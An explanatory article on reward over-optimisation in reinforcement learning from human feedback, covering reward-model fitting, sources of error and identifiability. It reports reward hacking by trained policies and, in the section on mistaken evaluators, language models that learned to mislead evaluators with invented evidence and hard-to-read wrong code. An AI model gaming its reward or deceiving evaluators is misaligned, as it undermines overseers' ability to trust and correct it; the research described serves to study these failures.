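# Over-optimisation of rewards learned from preferences

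## How a policy is trained on a reward learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a computer system for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. People compare pairs of examples of the system's behaviour, a statistical model turns their choices into a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to collect as much of that reward as it can. The reward is only an estimate of what people want, and the algorithm tends to find behaviour for which the estimate is too high. The reward can therefore keep rising while the system's behaviour stops improving or gets worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

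The method grew out of work on simulated robots and video games and became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, motivate it with the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is not clear which. If the function is only a rough guess, the robot may learn to score well without scrambling the egg. A person can still tell a good attempt from a bad one, even when the robot's joints are so unlike a human body that nobody could demonstrate the task.

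The true reward, r, expresses what the people giving the comparisons want, and usually nobody can observe it. Training instead uses the learned reward, r̂, which is an estimate fitted to their comparisons.

### States, actions and returns

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces the basic terms with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The state, s, is the current temperature. The action, a, is to turn the heater on or off. The reward, r(s, a), is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy, π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A simple policy turns the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. In harder problems, the policy is a neural network.

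Some numbers help with the rest. Let the heater add two degrees per step, and let an unheated room lose one. Starting from 65°F, the simple policy takes the room through 65, 67, 69, 71, 70, 69, 71 and so on round the same loop. This sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and its rewards are 0, 0, and then 1 at every step for ever. To get a single number out of an endless series, reinforcement learning shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1. The discounted return is

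r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the thermostat's trajectory has a return of 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards, so 65°F has a value of 8.1 and 69°F, where the rewards start at once, has a value of 10. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter much to the return, which is ten steps at γ = 0.9 and a hundred at γ = 0.99.

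A segment is a stretch of a trajectory that a person sees and judges. Its partial return is the sum of the rewards inside it. The segment 67, 69, 71 has a partial return of 2, and the segment 65, 67, 69 has a partial return of 1.

### Fitting a reward to the comparisons

If there is no reward formula, someone who lives in the room can compare many pairs of such segments and pick the more comfortable one in each. The first stage of the method looks for a function r̂ that would account for these choices.

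The usual link between rewards and choices is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden strength p, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e raised to some score makes the probability depend only on the difference between the two scores. For segments, the score is the sum of the learned rewards, R̂, and the model becomes

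P(A preferred to B) = logistic(R̂(A) − R̂(B)), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose r̂ currently agrees with the thermostat's reward, and let A be the segment 67, 69, 71 and B the segment 65, 67, 69. A's total reward under r̂ is 1 higher than B's, so the predicted probability that the person picks A is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. Equal totals would give 0.5, and a lead of 3 would give 0.95. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings use the same idea, since the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other.

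Fitting means adjusting r̂ until the predicted probabilities match the choices as well as they can. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, which adds up, over all the pairs, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made:

loss(r̂) = −Σ log P(preferred segment beats the other one)

If the person picks A in the example, the pair adds −ln 0.73 = 0.31 to the loss. If the person picks B, it adds 1.31, and the next adjustment shifts the two sums in favour of B. Minimising this loss is maximum likelihood estimation. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, show that when r̂ is a weighted sum of known features, this stage reduces to logistic regression on the feature differences between the two options.

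The model makes the strong assumptions that people judge segments only by their total reward and that their mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap between the totals widens. Each choice also provides little information. In the example, the steps at 67 and 69 occur in both segments and cancel, so the comparison depends only on the gap between r̂ at 71 and r̂ at 65. It does not show whether 71 is pleasant or 65 is unpleasant.

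### Training the policy on the fitted reward

The second stage treats r̂ as given, exactly as if the environment supplied it. The aim is now to find the policy that maximises

E[ r̂(s₀, a₀) + γr̂(s₁, a₁) + γ²r̂(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where the expectation runs over the trajectories that the policy itself produces. From here on this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and any suitable algorithm will do. A common family, policy gradient methods, works by trial and error. The algorithm runs the policy for a while and scores every step with r̂. It then makes an action more likely if the return that followed was higher than expected, and less likely if it was lower. Then it runs the changed policy and does the same again, often for millions of steps. Human judgement enters this loop only through r̂.

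The two stages therefore have different objectives. The first trains the reward model to predict choices between short segments already collected, with every step in a segment counting equally. The second trains the policy to maximise a discounted sum of the learned reward over long trajectories, in whatever states the new policy reaches. A reward model that predicts the choices well does not ensure that the policy will behave well.

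The thermostat example shows how badly this can go. Suppose that every segment in the data lies between 60 and 75°F, and that r̂ equals the true reward throughout that range. From 75 to 90°F the network outputs 0, and above 90°F it happens to output 3. Starting from 69°F, the sensible policy has a learned return of 10. A policy that never turns the heater off receives 1.9 in the first two steps, passes 90°F on the eleventh, and then receives 3 per step for ever. Its learned return is 11.3, so the algorithm should choose it, even though its true return is 1.9. The cross-entropy loss doesn't reflect this error because none of the comparisons involved a hot room.

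### The deep-learning version of 2017

Learning from comparisons is older than deep reinforcement learning, but the earlier systems handled only small tasks, with about four degrees of freedom, and assumed a reward that was linear in hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, replaced those features with neural networks and made the method work on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. They also had people compare short clips instead of whole trajectories. They collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as the closest earlier work, but used less than ten times as much human time.

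Three processes ran at the same time. In the first, the policy acted and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained it to increase the reward predicted by r̂. In the second, a person compared pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour and chose one, declared a tie or said the two could not be compared. The third kept refitting r̂ to these answers, counting a tie as half a vote for each clip and leaving out incomparable pairs.

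Most of the people comparing clips were contractors, who had a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds per pair on average. Their instructions were to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in it. For the Atari games, they were also to ignore how the player had got into its situation. These instructions pushed people towards the kind of judgement that the Bradley–Terry model on summed rewards assumes.

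The clips that people judged were very short, lasting 1.5 seconds in the robotics tasks (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) and 1.7 seconds in Atari (25 steps). The reward sums fitted to these judgements had no discounting. According to a footnote in the paper, this treats people as indifferent to when things happen within a clip, and explicit discounting would also have been a reasonable choice. The policies were trained with discounting, using two standard policy gradient algorithms: trust region policy optimisation with γ = 0.995 for the robots, and advantage actor-critic with γ = 0.99 for Atari. These discount factors correspond to effective horizons of 200 and 100 steps, so the horizon was three to thirteen times the length of a clip in the robotics tasks and about four times in Atari.

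The team changed the Bradley–Terry formula in one way that many later accounts leave out. They assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, because people make mistakes at a fairly constant rate, however obvious the right answer is. This would change the probability of 0.73 from the thermostat example to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 = 0.71, and would keep every prediction between 0.05 and 0.95.

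With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots came close to the scores that ordinary reinforcement learning reached with the true reward. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the policies learned a good deal on most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. The most convincing demonstration was on a task with no reward function to compare against, where a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Each curve for human feedback comes from a single run, so small differences between the curves mean little.

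Robots trained on a reward learned from 1,400 comparisons, generated automatically from the true reward, did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward itself. This suggests that a more accurate reward is not always a better one to train on. The paper's tentative explanation is that the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually comes just before success, which made the task easier to learn. Errors in r̂ can also do harm. In an early example from the same paper, a Pong policy trained only on comparisons from the start of training sometimes learned to keep rallies going endlessly without trying to score.

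### One score for a whole response

In the language-model version the state is a prompt x, the action is a complete response y, and r̂(x, y) is one number given at the end. Nothing follows from the response, since the next prompt comes from a dataset whatever the model wrote. Lambert notes that implementations usually set γ = 1, so that every token (a word or piece of a word) counts as part of the same action. The sum in the Bradley–Terry formula shrinks to a single term, and the loss for one comparison is

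−log logistic( r̂(x, chosen response) − r̂(x, rejected response) ).

Liu and colleagues give an example from a public dataset. A user asked two models whether they knew who the South African president was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The user preferred the other's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The reward model, the network that learns from such pairs, is usually a language model. Its developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score.

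OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 set the pattern for the full procedure. According to Lambert, the developers first taught a text-predicting model to follow instructions, using about 10,000 examples. They then trained a reward model on comparisons of responses to 33,000 prompts, and finally ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Unlike the Atari players, whose networks started from random settings, the policy in the last step starts as a capable model. That model serves as the reference policy, π_ref, and developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from it.

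The standard measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given prompt it is

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ],

with the average taken over responses y drawn from the new policy π. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π puts more weight on responses that were improbable under π_ref.

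A learned reward can also steer a model's output without further training. In best-of-n sampling, the model draws n responses from the reference policy, and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose the reference policy gives just two responses to some prompt, each half of the time, and r̂ is higher for one of them. Best-of-4 returns the lower-scoring response only when all four draws produce it, which happens one time in sixteen. The probabilities move from 1/2 and 1/2 to 15/16 and 1/16, a KL divergence of 0.46 nats. Lambert observes in the web edition of the book that reinforcement learning typically goes a good deal further from the reference policy than best-of-n does.

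### Learned rewards beside checkable ones in 2026

Since late 2024, much of the reinforcement learning of language models has switched to a second kind of reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the response, for instance by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution or by running the model's code against tests. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) says that this method optimises a policy over prompts in the same way as training on a learned reward, but uses a different reward. A checkable reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and it exists only where somebody can supply answers to check against.

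Learned rewards are used for many of the tasks that a verifier can't check, and current recipes combine the two. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two open models, describes a joint stage in which either a verifier or a reward model scores each sample, depending on the task. For the larger model, NVIDIA then trained a separate "alignment teacher", mainly on human preferences, to make it good at conversation. The final model was trained to imitate both this teacher and specialist models for reasoning, software and vision. The alignment teacher supplied the target for 20% of the prompts in the first round of imitation and 30% in the second.

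Many developers now use generative reward models, which write out an assessment of a response before scoring it. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which such models generalised better than plain Bradley–Terry ones, which lowers the risk that the policy exploits flaws in the reward model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) keeps part of the older mathematics, training its generative reward model on pairs of responses with a log-sigmoid loss similar to the one above.

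*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) departs further from the 2017 design by dropping conventional reward models altogether. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy network also acts as the judge, scoring responses using written criteria called rubrics. It is trained by reinforcement learning on its judging as well, and the whole process uses only a small set of human annotations. The reward is still a model's estimate of quality, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that scoring by rubric depends strongly on the quality of the verifier. Rubrics can also be combined with preference-trained rewards. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes searching for rubrics that agree with reward models trained on the preferences of ordinary users and of experts who know the company's policies. It is hard to say how much of the training at the leading companies still uses learned rewards because, as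 Lambert points out, the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of how they train them.

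## Where the errors in a learned reward come from

Suppose people went on comparing segments of the same kind for ever, and the same fitting procedure used all their answers. The learned reward would settle on some function, r̂_∞. On a common scale, the error of a reward fitted to n comparisons is then the sum of two parts:

r̂_n − r = (r̂_n − r̂_∞) + (r̂_∞ − r)

The first part of the error comes from chance in which pairs were sampled and how people answered, and it shrinks as the number of comparisons, n, grows. Small or noisy datasets mostly add to this part. The second part remains however many comparisons of the same kind people make. It comes from behaviour that the data leave out, features that merely accompany good behaviour, evaluators' mistakes, and wrong assumptions about what people compare when they choose.

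### Too few comparisons, or noisy ones

In the thermostat example, segment A's total reward is 1 higher than segment B's, and people pick A 73% of the time. An estimate of that gap from n independent choices has a standard error of 1/√(n × 0.73 × 0.27). This is 0.23 for a hundred choices and 0.023 for ten thousand, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many comparisons.

Neural networks have no such simple formula, but Tien, He and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In simulated tasks with a known true reward, they ran a well-trained policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in, and labelled the trajectory with the higher true reward in each pair as the preferred one. Then they fitted r̂ to these preferences, trained a policy on r̂ and scored that policy with the true reward.

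In the HalfCheetah task, a simulated animal has to run, and the true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed. When r̂ was learned from 780 comparisons, the policy trained on r̂ had a return of 1,608 under r̂, and a policy trained on the true reward had 1,101. Their true returns were 1,627 and 3,447, so r̂ ranked them in the wrong order. With 52,326 comparisons, r̂ ranked the policy trained on the true reward higher, by 816 to 191.

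Random mistakes did more harm than one would expect, since they too ought to average out or, at worst, make every gap look smaller. In one experiment, a simulated person who sometimes chose at random picked the worse trajectory in fewer than 3% of pairs, yet the resulting policies were much worse than those trained on error-free choices. Adding more of these noisy comparisons appeared to make the policies even worse. The drop in performance was large when the inputs to r̂ also included irrelevant features.

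Noisy labels are harder to tell from a bad reward model when the labels come from real people. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a reward model trained on 160,800 pairs of responses published by the AI company Anthropic. The model scored the rejected response higher in 26% of the pairs, even though it had trained on them. But many pairs were close to ties. The language model GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of them. When it did find a difference, it agreed with the human choice 86% of the time if the reward model had matched that choice both before and after training on the dataset, and 34% of the time if the reward model had matched it at neither point. Some of the 26% therefore probably have doubtful labels, although GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model are both language models and could share a bias.

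### Behaviour missing from the comparisons

The number of comparisons is a poor guide to how much behaviour they cover. Each of Tien and colleagues' largest datasets contains 52,326 comparisons, but these are all the possible pairs of just 324 trajectories.

In one of their tasks, a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon. The true reward includes a penalty on the distance between spoon and mouth. Most trajectories in the data approach the mouth from the front, where the signed difference in position shrinks along with the distance. Behind the mouth, the signed difference would turn negative. The fitted reward relied on the signed difference, so it kept rising as the spoon went past the mouth, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

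This reward ranked 97.6% of the test comparisons correctly, but the robot trained on it succeeded in only 60% of attempts, against 99% for one trained on the true reward. With 780 comparisons from 40 trajectories, the success rate was only 6%. More data of the same kind helped, probably because a larger set of trajectories contains a few more that stray past the mouth. If none of them did, further comparisons would not correct the error.

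Reward models for real robots show a similar weakness. *Position* (2026) tests three of them on videos of robots failing, such as by hitting a bowl or spilling nuts beside a plate. All three gave rising rewards throughout, even during the failure. As tasks got more complex, their rankings of whole attempts became close to random. The paper attributes this to a lack of recorded failures and argues that the models need more examples of bad behaviour. That is plausible, but complex tasks may also be harder to score for other reasons.

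### Features that accompany good behaviour

A learned reward gives weight to anything that helps predict people's choices, whether or not they care about it. Tien and colleagues call the result causal confusion. Their clearest example is Reacher, a task in which a two-jointed arm should bring its tip to a target. The inputs to r̂ included joint speed, which is not part of the true reward but was slightly correlated with it in the data. The fitted reward gave speed a small positive weight, so the trained arm folded up and spun very fast, which made the speed term enormous.

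The spinning arm had a learned return of 45, against 3 for an arm trained on the true reward, while the true returns were −43 and −6. Since r̂ scored the worse behaviour higher, a failure of the reinforcement learning algorithm can't explain the result. Removing the irrelevant inputs improved performance drastically. More comparisons barely helped, as these success rates show:

| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 | 52,326 | Trained on true reward |
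|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| Reacher | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| Itch scratching | 0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97% |

In the itch-scratching task, removing irrelevant inputs and enlarging the network did not solve the problem either. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input that directly recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch.

#### Length

For language models, the best-documented feature of this kind is response length. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained reward models and then policies on three datasets: WebGPT, which contains human judgements of long answers; Stack, which uses upvotes from a technical question-and-answer site; and RLCD, which consists of automatically generated pairs.

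| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always picking the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between learned reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the gain in learned reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

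The choices showed a fairly weak preference for longer responses, but the learned reward favoured them strongly. On WebGPT, training raised the average response length from 100 to 230 tokens. The researchers sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and measured the gain in reward within each bin to find out how much of the total gain came from length. On WebGPT there was almost no gain within bins, so almost all of it came from length.

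Replacing the reward model with a formula that only rewarded getting close to a target length worked about as well as the learned reward. Language models judged each policy's responses against those of the model before reinforcement learning, and these judges may favour long answers. Such a bias cannot be the whole explanation, because the longest of eight responses from the original model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, although those responses were longer than the ones from the policy trained on length.

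Length is sometimes a good sign, since a longer answer can contain more information, but a reward model may learn little else. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often, the correlation with length disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. Balancing worked well on Stack, where the resulting policy wrote shorter answers and beat the standard one 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

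#### Format, tone and traces of the dataset

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared reward models with people. A language model rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, four reward models disagreed with the majority of judges in 39% of cases, and in more than half of the cases for jargon and vagueness. They disagreed in only about 15% of cases for lists, because people also liked lists.

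The training data contained some of the same biases. Annotators had chosen the response with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. Further training on pairs in which the exaggerated response loses reduced the average disagreement to 32.5%. Different data can therefore correct part of an error that more of the same data would leave in place.

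Revel and colleagues distinguish "target" features, which developers want a reward model to learn, from "spoiler" features, which it learns by accident. They estimated how much each of 19 features added to the score. Before training on Anthropic's dataset, the model scored a harmless response 0.85 points lower than an otherwise similar harmful one. After training, it scored the harmless response 2.09 points higher, as intended for a target feature. Training also reduced the bonus for eloquence, a spoiler, from 1.40 to 0.81, but didn't eliminate it. Tone had a smaller effect. When another language model reworded responses while keeping their meaning, the reward model agreed with people on 71% of pairs, down from 74%.

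Some of what reward models learn reflects how researchers collected the data. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a reward model 25 times on different parts of each of two datasets, leaving each comparison out of five runs. This let them measure how much training on a comparison improved the model's prediction of it. In one dataset, 21 language models had written the responses, and which of them wrote a response had a strong influence. The reward models did markedly worse on unseen pairs in which a usually popular language model had lost. In the other dataset, the reward models did poorly on unseen choices by less-educated users, nearly all of whom the organisers had recruited in a separate second wave.

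The reward models also predicted that people would prefer long, compliant responses. They predicted the exceptions correctly, such as a preferred one-word answer or refusal, mainly by memorising them. These findings are associations, and the estimates are rough because each comparison used five held-out runs, but a larger reward model led to the same conclusions.

### Evaluators who are mistaken or see only part of what happened

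More comparisons from the same evaluators make r̂ a more exact copy of their judgement, including its faults. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when a policy trains on such a reward. In a reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, too little time to read the passage carefully. In a programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. The researchers could check the evaluators' decisions against known answers in the reading task and full sets of tests in the programming task.

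For the reading task, one reward model was trained on earlier human judgements of such arguments, and another on general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The programming task had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so a program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests, which imitated what evaluators tended to check.

Training increased the share of outputs that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. Evaluators also became more likely to accept a wrong output:

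| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The policies misled evaluators in different ways. In the reading task, wrong answers now came with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Wrong programs passed all the tests evaluators wrote and were harder to read. When the researchers trained on actual correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the problem.

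In the reading task, these evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time when choosing between two options, even before any reinforcement learning. The experiment shows what happens when the work is too hard for the time available, and people with more time might do better. It also doesn't show which of the reward models' errors came from human judgments and which arose in fitting the models.

Sometimes the evaluator's choices depend on information that the reward model lacks. In another version of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues removed information about the food's location from the inputs to r̂, although the choices still depended on it. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when r̂ had all the inputs. A policy with the same reduced inputs succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward.

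### What an ordinary test set misses

Developers usually check a reward model on held-out comparisons. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which r̂ gives the higher total to the option the evaluator chose. If the pairs come from the same source as the training data, this is a good test for errors due to a small sample, but it can miss errors with other causes.

Behaviour that is absent from the source has no weight in the average. Tien and colleagues compared a large and a small reward network using EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of states and actions. On the kind of data used for fitting, the large network was closer to the true reward than the small one (0.21 against 0.23). On the states that policies reached in training, it was further away (0.71 against 0.60).

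A misleading feature can raise a learned reward's test accuracy, because it predicts choices equally well in the training and test sets. On RLCD, a rule that uses only length predicts 63% of the choices correctly.

The test labels contain evaluators' mistakes too. If the same fault always misleads evaluators, and makes them choose the worse response in 10% of the pairs, a reward model that copies them scores 100% and the true reward scores 90%. Something similar happened in Wen and colleagues' programming task, where evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two simplest tests (0.59) than with whether it passed all of them (0.49).

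Changing the source of the test pairs exposes some of these errors. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses four test sets, one for each combination of prompts that are new or familiar to the reward model and responses from language models that are new or familiar to it. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups of users or all the responses from particular models. Neither method reveals a mistake that the new evaluators share with the old ones. Finding those mistakes requires better labels, such as the judgements of people with unlimited time, or answers that someone can check.

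## What comparisons leave undetermined about reward and discount factor

Better labels and more varied data would remove many of these errors, but some ambiguity about the reward would remain. Even if the Bradley–Terry formula described people's choices exactly, and they compared every possible pair of segments any number of times, several different rewards could fit the data equally well. This is harmless if those rewards all have the same best policies, but sometimes their best policies differ.

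Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, define a formal test of identifiability. Given unlimited comparisons between segments of one fixed length, a model of people's choices is identifiable if every best-fitting combination of reward and discount factor has the same optimal policies as the true combination. The usual model, in which people judge segments by partial return, fails this test in several situations.

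### A constant, the discount factor and the size of a prize

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal, where the task ends, and every step on the way has a true reward of −1. The best policy takes the shortest route. Now add 2 to the reward for every step, so that each one gives +1. When two three-step segments are compared, both sums go up by 6. Their difference and the predicted choice stay the same, so the cross-entropy loss is the same for both rewards. But a policy trained on the shifted reward should avoid the goal, because no more reward comes after it. With γ = 0.9 and the goal five steps away, the original reward gives a return of −4.1 for going straight to the goal and −10 for wandering forever. After the shift, the returns are 4.1 and 10.

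The constant is harmless in tasks that never end, such as the thermostat's, because it raises every policy's return by the same amount. It is also harmless if all trajectories have the same length. Knox and colleagues suspect that this is one reason researchers so often give their tasks a fixed length, as Christiano's team did in 2017. In Knox and colleagues' own grid worlds, where the task could end early, the partial-return model did extremely badly until they corrected for the problem.

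The comparisons can also fail to determine γ. If an agent can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 on the next step, taking 1 now is better at γ = 0.4, where the later reward is worth 0.8, but waiting is better at γ = 0.9, where it is worth 1.8. People who compare single steps by their reward prefer the step with the higher reward whatever γ is, so their choices don't show which policy they would want. Longer segments help only if people discount rewards within them and the fitted formula includes that discounting. The 2017 formula didn't include it, so the researchers had to choose γ independently of the comparisons.

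The remaining problem arises when people make no mistakes. Suppose that a safe action always gives a reward of 0, and a gamble gives either 11 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better action. If the prize were 9 instead of 11, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the safe action would be better. But people who always pick the step with the higher reward would make the same choices in both cases, because they would prefer winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing.

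Their other counterexample involves no chance. Suppose, for example, that a direct exit carries a penalty of 10 and a detour takes two steps with a penalty of 4 each. A single detour step has a smaller penalty than the direct exit, and it still would if the penalty per step were 6. But the detour's total penalty would then be 12 instead of 8, making the direct exit the better route.

Mistakes in people's choices can help determine the size of a reward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people would choose the safe outcome over the prize about once in 60,000 times if the prize were worth 11, and once in 8,000 if it were worth 9. Unlimited data would reveal the difference, but a real dataset would not, especially if people also gave careless answers at a constant rate. If all the rewards were ten times smaller, people would choose the prize 75% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second,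 and about a thousand comparisons could tell the two apart.

### Which changes to a reward no comparison can detect

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) asked more generally which changes to a reward leave all comparisons unchanged. They took γ as known and allowed segments of different lengths, including an empty one. They also let the reward depend on the state that follows the action, which makes it a function of the whole transition (s, a, s′).

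| Unlimited comparisons of | Changes they can't detect |
|---|---|
| Segments of any length, with Bradley–Terry noise | Changes to transitions that can't happen |
| Whole trajectories from a starting state, with Bradley–Terry noise | Changes to transitions that no trajectory can reach; potential shaping |
| Segments of any length, without noise | Changes to transitions that can't happen; multiplying all rewards by a positive number; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |
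| Whole trajectories from a starting state, without noise | At least changes to unreachable transitions, potential shaping and multiplying by a positive number |

Noisy comparisons of arbitrary segments determine the reward almost completely, including any constant added to every step. A comparison between a single step and an empty segment depends only on that step's reward. When two segments have equal length, the constant always cancels. In practice, though, nobody asks people to compare a clip with an empty one.

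Potential shaping means replacing r(s, a, s′) with

r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is a function of the state that is 0 wherever the task ends and, here, has the same value in all starting states. Over a whole trajectory, each +Φ cancels against the −Φ of the next step, and only −Φ(s₀) is left. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. The cancellation depends on using the same γ throughout. If a developer trains the policy with a different discount factor, two rewards that the comparisons couldn't distinguish may lead to different policies.

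Skalse and colleagues conclude that most of this ambiguity doesn't matter for finding an optimal policy in the same environment. The gamble illustrates why noiseless comparisons are an exception. Moving to a new environment is riskier. A transition that can't happen in a simulator may be possible for a real robot, and comparisons made in the simulator don't limit the reward that r̂ gives that transition.

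### Judging decisions instead of rewards

People may not judge segments by partial return. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall but hasn't hit it yet, so it has lost no reward. In the other, the car avoids a crash but scrapes the wall and loses a little reward. Partial return therefore ranks the first clip higher, even though that car is about to crash.

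They propose that people judge the decisions in a segment. Let V*(s) be the highest expected return available from state s, and let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. The regret of a segment σ adds up what its decisions lose:

regret(σ) = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)] = −Σ A*(s_t, a_t)

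The probability of a choice is then

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(regret(B) − regret(A)).

If a robot receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal, every two-step segment that stops short of the goal has a partial return of −2. Two steps towards the goal have a regret of 0, while two steps away from it have a regret of 4, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

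This model removes the earlier ambiguities. Adding 2 to the reward at every step would make staying away from the goal a good decision, so people would make different choices. The discount factor affects Q* and V* even for one-step segments. With a prize of 11, the gamble has no regret whether it wins or loses, while playing safe has a regret of 0.5. With a prize of 9, the gamble has a regret of 0.5 and playing safe has none.

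Knox and colleagues proved that the regret model is identifiable, with or without noise. A segment has zero regret if all its decisions are optimal and positive regret otherwise, so with unlimited comparisons, the segments with only optimal decisions rank highest. Any reward and discount factor that reproduce the comparisons must rank the same segments highest. They may differ from the true r and γ, but they give the same optimal actions in every state and therefore the same optimal policies.

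The proof works because the model assumes people already have much of the knowledge that training is supposed to produce. Someone who can reliably tell optimal decisions from worse ones already knows, in effect, the best policy. The guarantee also covers only one environment. Optimal advantages can be computed from Q*, and Skalse and colleagues proved that such data do not constrain an action's expected reward at all wherever the action's effects change, provided that rewards may depend on the next state.

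### What people judge in practice

The main evidence for the regret model comes from a delivery game that Knox and colleagues ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants watched a van move around a ten-by-ten grid. The reward was 50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either one ended the game. A normal road square gave −1 and a brick one −2, a coin added 1, and a roadblock subtracted 1. The researchers expressed these rewards in dollars and taught people the rules by letting them drive. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After the researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep, 1,812 choices from 50 people remained.

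Predicting 50% every time would have given a mean cross-entropy loss of 0.69. The partial-return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which means they typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 54% and 57% respectively. Neither was a strong predictor, although some of the answers were ties, which no model can predict with confidence. In a separate test that held the difference in partial return constant, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's prospects more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

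When the researchers divided the data into sets of roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, rewards fitted with the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than those fitted with the partial return model. With 180 or more comparisons, both models always led to near-optimal policies. The data somewhat favoured partial return, because the researchers had collected part of it specifically to help that model. Without that part, the partial return model produced policies worse than choosing actions at random.

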